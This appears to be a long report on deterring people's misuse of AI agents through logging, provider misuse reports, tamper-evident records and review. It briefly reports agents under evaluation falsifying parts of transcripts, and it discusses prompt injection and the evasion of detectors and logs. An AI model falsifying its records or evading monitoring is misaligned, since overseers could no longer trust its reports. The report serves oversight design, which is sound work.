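An experiment with about 2,000 people, 250 in each of the eight combinations, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 25% to 15%. Detecting a fall from 25% to 20% would take about 8,000 people, roughly as many as took part in all 13 experiments by Köbis and colleagues. With bonuses of less than a dollar each, even the larger experiment should be affordable.

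A $1 fine is a much weaker penalty than losing a job, so a null result would not prove that records fail to deter employees. A company could run a version with higher stakes by keeping records on everyone and telling randomly chosen offices first that their records will be reviewed. Investigators would then check samples from every office without knowing which offices had been told.

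## What AI companies' misuse reports show

Nobody seems to have run a trial to test whether recording deters people from misusing AI agents, but the companies that sell access to AI models already record many of their customers' instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on some of the misuse they find. These reports are probably the largest body of evidence on people who misuse AI while being recorded, although the companies collected that evidence to stop misuse, not to measure deterrence.

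### What providers record and what they tell customers

Businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models through an API. According to OpenAI's documentation, it keeps logs of API use by default to monitor for abuse. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone's safety depends on it. The logs may contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the labels that automated classifiers attach to them.

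With OpenAI's approval, a business can have its content left out of these logs, which is called zero data retention. The business then becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can check them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it notifies the customer in writing first. Advance notice is fair to an honest business with one bad employee, but it also gives a dishonest business a chance to leave before the change takes effect.

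According to its privacy pages, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Users can delete their chats, but deletion doesn't reliably remove flagged ones. In the deterrence model's terms, users can't reliably undo capture once the system has recognised possible misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in 2026 about zero retention for their strongest models. In June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses for at least 30 days on its most capable models, including for businesses that had zero retention on older ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised on 19 August to keep offering zero retention. Two weeks later, Anthropic began to reverse its policy after complaints from business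 customers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

OpenAI's alternative is a system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the older safety checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately, but some misuse shows only across many, so the new software looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Software could therefore review everything, but no one at OpenAI can read the text to check whether a flag is right unless the customer shares it, which a guilty customer has little reason to do.

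Providers also tend to know only their direct customer. If the telephone company built its agent on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's log would show the company's account, and only the company could link a request to the employee. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses, emails the customer when it confirms abuse and usually allows time to fix the problem. Unlike the hospital emails that cut repeat snooping, which went to the person who had opened the file, Microsoft's email goes to the business, so it can deter the employee only if the business passes it on.

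OpenAI's documentation describes in some detail what the company stores, but it doesn't give the chance that a person will read any particular conversation, so users have to guess.

### People who misuse a service they know is monitored

Some users evidently guess that the risk is low, or don't care. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian romance scam who used ChatGPT for their business. A few asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators at a scam centre in Myanmar asked about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. They were at least thinking about the sanction, as Becker's model assumes, but they asked about it on a service where OpenAI could read the question.

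Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes three accounts whose users worked for Iranian state propaganda bodies. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they apparently took no precautions against being read, because they repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles in conversation. They may have thought that nobody would look, or that an American company could do nothing to an Iranian official except close the account, and the conversations can't show which. The first belief corresponds to a low p in the model and the second to a low S.

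Neither a refusal nor the recording of their chats deterred one ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The chat record was excellent evidence of the campaign. OpenAI banned the account and found posts online that matched the plan.

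Cases like these show that monitoring a service doesn't deter everyone from misusing it, and that the records can support bans and referrals. Both companies share findings with other firms, and Anthropic also reports passing intelligence to the authorities. The companies publish little about what the authorities did next, so the only sanction readers can usually confirm is the loss of an account.

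The companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel, not typical. Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing to catch serious offenders and in drawing attention to misuse by Chinese competitors or the Chinese state.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a statistical study. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, so most of these people were directing an agent and not just asking a chatbot questions.

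Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. They added these because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account was, not whether an attack succeeded.

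The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things. They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but note that more users were asking for help with intrusions already under way. This is reasonable evidence of a real shift, unless Anthropic had become better at detecting those requests in particular.

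The higher-risk share would rise if more higher-risk users misused the service, but also if monitoring deterred only low-risk users. The increase therefore doesn't show that monitoring failed to deter people. Suppose that 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk users misused the service in the first half, and that Anthropic caught them all. The higher-risk share would be 33%. If fear of a ban then drove away 61 of the low-risk users and none of the others, the share would rise to 56% even though misuse had fallen by 41%.

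The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues picked them because investigators knew enough about their activities to classify them. Serious cases probably get longer investigations, so they were more likely to qualify. A change in how investigators spent their time could also change the percentages.

### Coming back after a ban

A ban can stop misuse by taking away access, even if it deters no one, but only if the person can't easily return. Several banned users did return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the operator was back within days. Some of the research could have made a virus more dangerous. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts.

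OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the return of "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and concentrated on text and video scripts. Similarly, the intruders who saw a warning banner shortened their visits but kept coming. The scam centres also tended to restart after a disruption, with changes probably meant to avoid detection.

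Bans may work more often than these reports suggest, because operators who give up after a ban leave investigators with nothing further to report. If Anthropic banned 100 operators and 90 gave up, its next report could cover only the ten who returned. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of banned users who come back, which would be more useful than additional case studies. It can also be hard to tell whether an operator has returned. OpenAI noticed that an account spreading one campaign's material in 2026 had also shared images from an operation the company exposed in 2025, but judged this too little evidence to establish a connection.

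Sharing records between companies can make it harder for banned users to start again elsewhere. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI warned it about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT. In another case, Anthropic exposed an operation and OpenAI recognised it as the work of someone OpenAI had banned the year before.

Stolen logins are a harder problem because the log identifies the key's rightful owner rather than the person using it. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on other people's access keys. The provider can cut off a stolen key, but the person using it loses nothing of their own.

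### Why more bans can mean less misuse

The number of detected cases depends on how hard a company looks, as with police databases. Ban counts can also overstate the number of offenders, because providers ban accounts and one person can have many. In this invented example, everyone who misuses a service makes ten harmful requests a year, however many accounts they use. In the second year, some casual offenders give up, but 100 determined ones respond to bans by opening five accounts each.

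| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the service | 1,000 | 700 |
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accounts they use | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Share of those accounts the provider detects | 10% | 20% |
| Accounts banned | 100 | 220 |

Misuse falls by 30% while bans more than double. Even if detection had stayed at 10%, bans would have risen to 110.

The count also leaves out any misuse the provider missed, and even some large operations are hard to detect. Anthropic found a Chinese company that used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A smaller operation of the same kind would be easier to miss. OpenAI also describes a "gray zone" of requests, such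 as translating a message or building a website, that could be innocent or criminal depending on what the user does next.

As with police searches, repeating the same check regularly would be more informative. Anthropic has done one check that it could repeat. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

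Providers could also test deterrence directly by showing a random half of new users a prominent notice explaining that software reviews their instructions and what happens to people who break the rules. The same classifier would check both groups. If one account in 1,000 is misused, about 350,000 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in misuse. That is a huge trial compared with those of police cameras, but not for a large AI company. As in a company trial, investigators should also check a sample without knowing who had seen the notice.

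### Models that no provider logs

Someone who wants to avoid a provider's record can download a model and run it on their own machine. That model may be less capable, which matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Most of the scammers' requests in OpenAI's October 2025 report were for simple tasks like translation, which older models do well. A weaker model is a bigger disadvantage for someone trying to break into a well-defended network. The largest downloadable models also need expensive hardware, and a company that rents it out may keep its own records.

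A downloadable model limits how much a provider's record can deter. Let H be the gain from misusing the best hosted model, D the gain from doing the same with a downloadable one, and c the cost of setting it up. If D is greater than c, a person stays with the hosted model only as long as

p × S < H − D + c.

Suppose a fraudster would make £1,000 with the hosted model, or £900 with the downloadable one minus £50 to set it up. Switching would leave him with £850, which is £150 less. An expected penalty of £500 would halve his profit if he had to stay with the hosted model, but he can switch as soon as the expected penalty exceeds £150. The provider would see his misuse stop and might count that as a success.

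So far, many offenders seem to prefer hosted models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. They had to disguise their location to use it, although Chinese models were available at home. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. Other offenders use both hosted and local models. OpenAI's February 2026 report says the Chinese police campaigns relied heavily on locally run models and used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so their reliance on local models may have had nothing to do with avoiding its logs.

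Blocking seems to have changed misusers' behavior more clearly than recording has. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities by collecting its answers as training material. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic logs the older Claude model too, so Zhipu was not avoiding records altogether. The covert research platform did try to avoid records, but it did so by sending its traffic through a zero-retention service, so it didn't need a downloadable model.

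Of the four kinds of principal, the anonymous criminal can most easily switch to a model whose use isn't recorded, and he already loses little when a provider closes his account. A provider's record may still help to catch him, but it can't deter him by more than the provider's model is worth to him over a weaker, unrecorded one.

A business can switch models too, though it may have to rebuild its software, and it remains a known company that courts and regulators can reach. It can also keep the same model and ask the provider not to retain its data. This helps a bank protect its clients' data, but if a business misuses the model, that business may hold the only full record of what it did.

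If an agency's leaders approve of the misuse, an outside provider's log restrains them only while they depend on that provider. An individual police officer can't use the licence-plate database outside the agency's system, but an agency can run its AI agents on its own machines. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models, so the ban didn't stop it from working.

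The telephone company's employee is the least able to avoid being recorded by switching AI agents, because he still needs the customer database. If he connects an outside agent to his work account, the AI provider's record disappears, but the database can still log the lookup under his name. The company should therefore keep its own log at the database, whichever model its staff use, and stop them from exporting the data to places where it can't monitor their use of it.

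## What an agent record must contain

The telephone company's database log would show that an employee's login accessed his former partner's address, but not what he asked the agent to do or whether it opened her account by mistake while doing something else. An agent record should show both. An entry for the lookup might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time and job number | 4 March, 14:02; job 8841 |
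| Principal | Employee 2207, under his own login |
| Instruction | "Is Emma Hale's address up to date?" |
| Agent | Customer service agent, version 3.2 |
| Permissions | May read customer accounts to answer service queries, under the rules of 1 February |
| Tool calls and results | Searched for the name and found customer 4052; opened the account; read the delivery address; found no open support ticket |
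| Approvals and overrides | Agent warned that there was no open ticket; employee chose to continue |
| Sub-agents | Search agent 17 did the lookup for job 8841 |

### What goes wrong without each field

Without the principal's name, the company knows that its agent read the address but has to work out which of its staff wanted it.

The record should include the instruction in the employee's own words, because a summary such as "address query" could describe an honest request or a dishonest one. If there is only a summary, the employee can also claim that the agent misunderstood. Exact words don't always reveal misuse, since people can hint at what they want or invent an innocent reason, as some police officers did when searching for number plates. But an invented reason gives investigators something to check. If the employee wrote that the customer had just rung, the company can look at its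 call records.

If the person who instructed an agent blames it for opening accounts, the company can give the same instruction to the same version and see whether it opens accounts without being told to. The company can't run that test if the record identifies the agent only as "assistant" and it has since updated the software.

The record must include the permissions in force when the agent acted, because rules change. Suppose that in April the company bans lookups without an open ticket, and in June an investigator finds the March lookup. Unless the entry shows which rules applied in March, the investigator could punish the employee for something the company allowed at the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would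 settle it, and who writes those records.

An agent record must include the details of each tool call as well as the tool's name. A draft internet standard on agent authorisation lists seven minimum fields for an audit log, but Zhao points out that they omit details such as an email's recipient. A company that recorded only these fields could log that its agent read a customer account without logging which customer's account it was.

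The result of the call shows whether the employee got the address or only an error message. But if the entry stores the address itself, anyone who can read the record can find out where she lives. Recording only the type of information, such as "delivery address", avoids this. Zhao's sample entries identify an email attachment by its hash, the kind of short code that São Paulo's police computed for each video. A plain hash would protect an address less well, because someone could hash every address in the country and look for a match.

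The record should also show what the agent read, because the harmful instruction may not have come from the principal. An email or web page can contain text that tricks an agent into doing something the principal didn't ask for, an attack called prompt injection. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that attributes every action to the instruction the agent was working under, whether or not the principal intended that action. The system doesn't try to determine whether an injection caused the action. If the record omits what the agent read, investigators can't use it to check an employee's claim, true or false, that the request came from a customer's email.

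An agent record must contain refusals as well as approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. A record of only the final email would not show the failed check. If the database refused the employee's first lookup and he then opened a false ticket, the refusal would be some of the best evidence that the ticket was false.

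A record of approval should contain more than a click in a chat window. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. A separate authorisation server holds an approval for one email that names the recipient and the attachment. For a second email, the agent's own log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no matching approval, so the email broke the policy. The click is still useful evidence against an employee because it suggests the warning was on his screen.

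Legislation leaves most of these choices to companies. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question. An agent that looks up telephone customers probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

### Losing track of the principal

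Agents often connect to a database with a secret key. If 40 employees' agents share one key, the database log lists all their lookups under one name. Comparing times may not show whose agent made a lookup, because several agents could be reading accounts in the same minute. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents.

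*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for requests that have valid credentials but cannot be traced to a task a person authorised. It describes these as more dangerous than requests with no credentials, because they pass every formal check.

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which accompany an agent's requests and can link each one to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. An attached "agent card" can add details such as the agent's goals and permissions. A service can refuse a request if the identifier is missing or inadequate. If the telephone company's database rejected every lookup that lacked an employee's number, a shared key would no longer conceal who made the lookup. The login system would have to supply the number, because an employee who typed it in himself might type a colleague's.

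Scheduled work causes a different problem. Suppose that in March the employee tells an agent to check his former partner's address every Monday and send him any change, and in May he moves to another department. In August the agent is still reading her account, although he hasn't opened it himself for months. If the record names the agent's current manager as the principal, it identifies an innocent person.

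Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, warn that agents can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They propose a named person for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow. They focus mainly on AI laboratories and support the proposal with precedents from other fields rather than a trial with agents, but the idea suits an agent record well. Each scheduled job could have an author, a current owner and an expiry date. If the owner leaves, the job could stop until somebody else accepts it. The author's name should stay in the record so that a new owner isn't blamed for a predecessor's instruction.

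Attribution is hardest when agents delegate to other agents. In the sample entry, the customer service agent hands the lookup to a search agent, so the database log may list only the search agent. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns that attribution disappears when a system summarizes its sub-agents' work as a decision by "the agent".

A common remedy is to number the whole job and have every agent pass on that number, along with the number of the task that called it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes both numbers among the fields to log whenever one agent calls another. An investigator can then trace the lookup back to the employee. The job number also groups everything that followed from one instruction, so a reviewer would see 1,000 lookups as one job, even though each would look ordinary on its own.

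Every agent in the chain has to pass the numbers on. If each does so 90% of the time, a request that goes through four handovers keeps its link to the principal only 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the time. In the deterrence model, the chance of attribution is then at most about 66%, however well the company checks its logins. The recording system that Nian and colleagues describe captured the agent that carried out each action, but not the full chain behind it.

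Reconstructing the chain afterwards is a poor substitute for recording it at the time. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22–24%. Even perfect attribution would identify only the agent that wrote the text, not the person who asked for it.

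When the agents belong to different companies, each company has only its own part of the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that each company sign its part and that a shared identity system join the parts together. Much of the necessary technology is still missing. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth handover.

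*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests building stopping points into long delegation chains. At each one, an agent would either accept liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability. Halting would deter misuse more, because the principal would have to confirm on the record what he wanted.

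None of this helps with a sub-agent that nobody knows about. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no methods to tell when an agent had created one. A company can limit the damage by blocking unregistered agents from its database.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who can't prevent an act from being recorded may try to edit the record afterwards. A hash chain is a common form of tamper-evident log. Each entry stores a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash.

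A toy version uses two-digit hashes. Each new hash is the last two digits of the sum of the new entry's customer number and 7 times the previous hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 0. The employee's lookup of customer 4052 is entry 3, and the last two columns show what happens if he changes the number to 4063.

| Entry | Customer | Hash | Customer after the edit | Hash after the edit |
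|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4127 | 27 | 4127 | 27 |
| 2 | 4385 | 74 | 4385 | 74 |
| 3 | 4052 | 70 | 4063 | 81 |
| 4 | 4419 | 09 | 4419 | 86 |
| 5 | 4260 | 23 | 4260 | 62 |

For the original entry 3, the sum is 7 × 74 + 4052 = 4570, which gives a hash of 70. If the employee changes the customer number but leaves the hash alone, the hash no longer matches the entry. If he corrects the hash to 81, entry 4 no longer matches, because its hash of 09 depends on the 70. He has to recalculate every hash from entry 3 to the end.

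Two digits are too few for real use. He could substitute customer number 4152 without anyone noticing, because it also gives a hash of 70. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, so in practice nobody can find a second entry with the same hash.

Hash chains also add little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for a system that checked each tool call and kept a signed, hash-chained record. An AI model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

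But whoever controls the log can recalculate all the hashes in moments, and the new chain will pass every internal check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore argues that people still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log. With digital signatures, only someone who holds the signing key can still rewrite the chain.

The remedy is to give an outsider a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor holds the hash 23 for entry 5 and the company's chain now gives 62, somebody has changed an earlier entry. The auditor doesn't need to see any customer data until there is a dispute. Some systems publish the hash on a blockchain, but a timestamping service or a regulator could keep it too.

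A hash of the log protects only the entries made before the company sends it. If the company sends one every midnight, an administrator who makes an improper lookup at 2 p.m. has ten hours to alter the log. Sending one every few minutes would cost little more and leave much less time.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The log protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

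In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs one coding agent keep a false record as it worked. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The record's hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

They also found gaps they hadn't planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once to SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, the program rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Everything in those records was accurate, and nothing in them indicated that calls were missing.

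Even careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave AI models and people a mixture of accurate records and records with one alteration. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the accurate ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the accurate ones.

A second record from another source worked much better. The researchers kept a separate record of what passed between the model and the software that ran it. Comparing the two exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 accurate records. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or up to 350 false alarms a day for a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day. The test also used scripted alterations, and an insider who could edit both records could make them agree.

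Few agents come with such a check. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the software running the agent wrote the record.

The telephone company already has a second source, because its database can log every lookup independently. If a lookup is in the database log but not in the agent record, that suggests an omission. The agent may have invented a lookup that appears only in its own record, or the call may have failed. An auditor needs the job number to match the two logs. In Zhao's example, one email lacks this number and a storage migration has destroyed the approval log for that hour, so an auditor can't determine whether anyone approved the email.

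The AI provider's copy can confirm what the employee typed, which the database log can't. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched their ledger exactly. A company that asks its provider not to retain data gives up this check on its own records.

### Who should control the record

Neither the employee nor his agent should be able to write, edit or switch off the record. Police officers in Rio de Janeiro who could leave their cameras off mostly did, and an employee planning to misuse an agent has even more reason to avoid being recorded. He may not need access to the log himself if his agent has it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who tells a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs, so it does, even though the insider has no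 special access himself.

Agents may also tamper with records without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents under evaluation at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale.

A safer design puts the recorder between the agent and its tools, under an account that neither the agent nor the employee can use. The recorder copies the instruction and each tool call as they pass through, so it doesn't rely on the agent's description of what it did. It can also refuse to forward any call that it can't record. Switching off the recorder would then stop the agent too, so an employee couldn't use the agent unrecorded that way. But a fault in the recorder would also stop everyone's work. A company might accept a short gap in the record for agents that book meeting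 rooms, but it shouldn't for agents that read customers' addresses.

Whoever administers the recorder probably directs agents too, so a different person should control the record of the administrator's own work. If the person directing the agents runs the whole organisation, as a police chief does, nobody inside it is independent enough, so a copy has to go to an outside body. In a firm of three people, the AI provider's log may be the only record that the owner can't change.

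### The case against recording everything

A missing field can ruin an investigation, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* against recording everything. An exhaustive record can be too complicated for a user to understand, inaccessible to the person the action harmed, and useless to anyone with the power to remedy the harm. It can also contain more information about workers and customers than any dispute requires. They worry that detailed logs will become a substitute for accountability.

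One study examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described a way of monitoring or tracing what an agent did. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, two clearly described a way to repair the damage, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge what had happened. One researcher did the main coding of the documents. The counts are better evidence of what developers write about than of how many companies lack these safeguards, since a paper about a coding agent, for example, has little reason to discuss complaints procedures.

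A company can work out which fields to record from the rules it wants to enforce. To enforce a ban on address lookups without an open ticket, for example, it needs to record the employee, the customer, the type of information returned, the ticket's status and the time, but not a video of the employee's screen. The best argument for recording more is that a company can't predict every question an investigator will ask, and nobody can add a missing field later.

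The instruction is the hardest field to decide on because it helps investigators distinguish misuse from malfunction, but an employee might mention an illness or a union dispute in it. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader only the detail needed for a legitimate purpose. The company could encrypt the instructions, let investigators open one only when the other fields suggest a breach, and keep a separate log of who opened it. Investigators would then miss some misuse that only the wording reveals, unless software scanned the instructions first.

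Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping one record and showing different parts of it to different people. Developers could see the detailed sequence of actions and errors, and auditors could see the permissions and the versions of the rules. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason claimed for it, how to challenge it and the organisation responsible. For the employee's former partner, this could be a short notice that an agent had read her delivery address on 4 March to answer a service query, which she would know she had never made.

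## Who reviews agent records, and what follows

The telephone company's record of its employee's lookup would be among thousands of records of honest work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent logs are often very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful information hard to find. Software can read every session, but misuse is so rare that most sessions the software flags will be innocent.

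### The arithmetic of automated review

In an invented example, an AI provider handles a million agent sessions a day, 100 of which are misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions. A second filter checks only the flagged sessions, keeping 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| Sessions left to read each day | Misuse | Honest | Reviewers needed, at 50 sessions each |
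|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 20,000 |
| After the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 202 |
| After the second filter | 81 | 200 | 6 |

Even with an error rate of 1%, only one in 112 of the detector's alerts is real. Someone who read 50 alerts a day would see misuse about once every two days and might stop expecting to find any. After the second filter, 29% of the alerts are real.

The table assumes that the two filters make independent errors. If both run on the same AI model, they will often flag the same innocent sessions. If the second filter kept half of the false alerts, about 5,000 would remain, and the provider would need 102 reviewers. A filter that uses different evidence, such as the company's call records, is more likely to make independent errors than one that reads the same text again. People also need to check the filters. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)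 warn in the Singapore Consensus that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify that the oversight works.

A smaller organisation can manage with fewer reviewers. If the telephone company had 10,000 sessions a day and the same rates, its detector would produce about 100 false alerts a day, which two people could read. The company could reduce that number further by checking for specific breaches, such as an address lookup without an open ticket.

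### Random sampling

If the provider's 202 reviewers instead read about 10,000 random sessions a day, they would expect to find one case of misuse a day, compared with 90 using the detector. Six reviewers reading 281 random sessions a day would find one about every five weeks.

Random sampling is harder to anticipate than a detector. An employee can try different wordings on harmless requests and learn which ones prompt a question from the company, but no wording affects a random draw. For most people, the detector is still the bigger threat, since it catches 90% of misuse and the sample covers only 1% of sessions. Sampling matters mainly for the few who have learned to evade the detector.

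Review also works better if the company samples risky actions more heavily. Suppose that address lookups occur in 5% of sessions and account for all the misuse. The same reviewers would find about 20 cases a day by sampling only those sessions. In the earlier example, raising the chance of review from 1% to 20% would raise the employee's expected penalty from £113 to £2,250. The company could tell staff about this policy without making it easier to evade, because nobody would know which lookups the company would pick.

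Sampling unflagged sessions is a poor way to find out how much misuse the detector misses. In the example, the detector misses ten cases among roughly 990,000 unflagged sessions, so reviewers would have to read about 99,000 to expect to find one. Investigators could instead write 100 realistic examples of misuse, mix them in with the real sessions and count how many the detector flags. However, this would test only the kinds of misuse they had thought of.

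### Telling the user

In the hospital trial, emails sent on the night of a breach cut repeat snooping by 95%. A company could send a similar notice while an agent is still working. But if every alert from the provider's detector led to an accusation, 9,999 honest people would be accused each day. Even after the second filter, 71% of the people accused would be innocent.

A notice can avoid this by stating a fact and asking a question, such as "Your agent opened this customer's account, which has no open support ticket. What was this for?" An honest employee can answer in a sentence, while one who misused the agent has to admit the breach, ignore the question or lie on the record.

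Notifying people promptly also teaches them what the company looks for. An employer can usually accept that, because an employee can't easily come back under another name. An AI provider has more reason to leave out the details when it writes to an anonymous customer, who can open another account and try a different wording. If the lookup could put somebody in danger, the company should cut off the employee's access and warn the person at risk before sending the employee anything.

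### Matching the response to the evidence

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is a good early response because the company can easily undo it if the alert was wrong. A telephone company might use a scale like this one:

| What the company knows | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened an account without an open ticket | Asks the employee why | Software |
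| The employee doesn't answer, or it happens several times | Blocks his agent from reading addresses | Software, with a human check within a day |
| The lookup had no work purpose | Warns him and tells the customer | A manager outside his team |
| He lied about the reason, or looked up someone he knows | Considers dismissal and a report to the police | A panel that has heard his side |

Milder penalties can deter more if managers are more willing to use them. After the restaurants in the theft study began monitoring servers, managers seldom fired those the software had caught. Suppose the telephone company's only penalty costs an employee £50,000, and managers impose it in half of confirmed cases. Once a reviewer has confirmed an employee's misuse, his expected loss is £25,000. If a scale of penalties led managers to act on 90% of confirmed cases, at an average cost to the employee of £30,000,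 his expected loss would rise to £27,000.

However, a scale of responses that starts with a warning may do little to deter a first offence. An employee who needs only one address might accept the warning to get it. The company should therefore tell staff that looking up a former partner brings the most serious response, even the first time.

### When the misuser is the boss

Reviewing agent records doesn't work if the person under investigation can stop the investigation. Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability requires a body that can question someone, judge the answers and demand a correction, and that a log only provides evidence for such a body. Only four of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described an independent check on an agent's work.

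In a company, alerts about a manager should go to someone whose pay and job that manager doesn't control. For the chief executive, that could be the board's audit committee. The committee would need the power to preserve the records and suspend the chief executive's access without asking permission. An owner who runs a small firm has no such committee, so a customer's complaint to a regulator or the police may be the only real check.

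The problem is worse when an agency's leaders approve of the misuse. An internal reviewer would compare the agent's actions with the leaders' wishes and find nothing wrong. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* argues that automated review will never reach its full potential while the police alone control the footage. It proposes treating footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public and widening access to it for research and oversight.

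Agent records are less suitable for wide access, because they can include private information about everyone an agency has searched for. Giving an outside inspector a legal right to the records would expose fewer people's information. The inspector should be able to copy records without the agency's consent, suspend an individual's access and publish findings. Publication matters most when the whole agency is at fault, because the inspector can't realistically suspend everyone and elected officials may act only under public pressure.

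### Four kinds of reader

| Who reads the record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | They know the work and can act the same day | They may depend on the people they would have to accuse |
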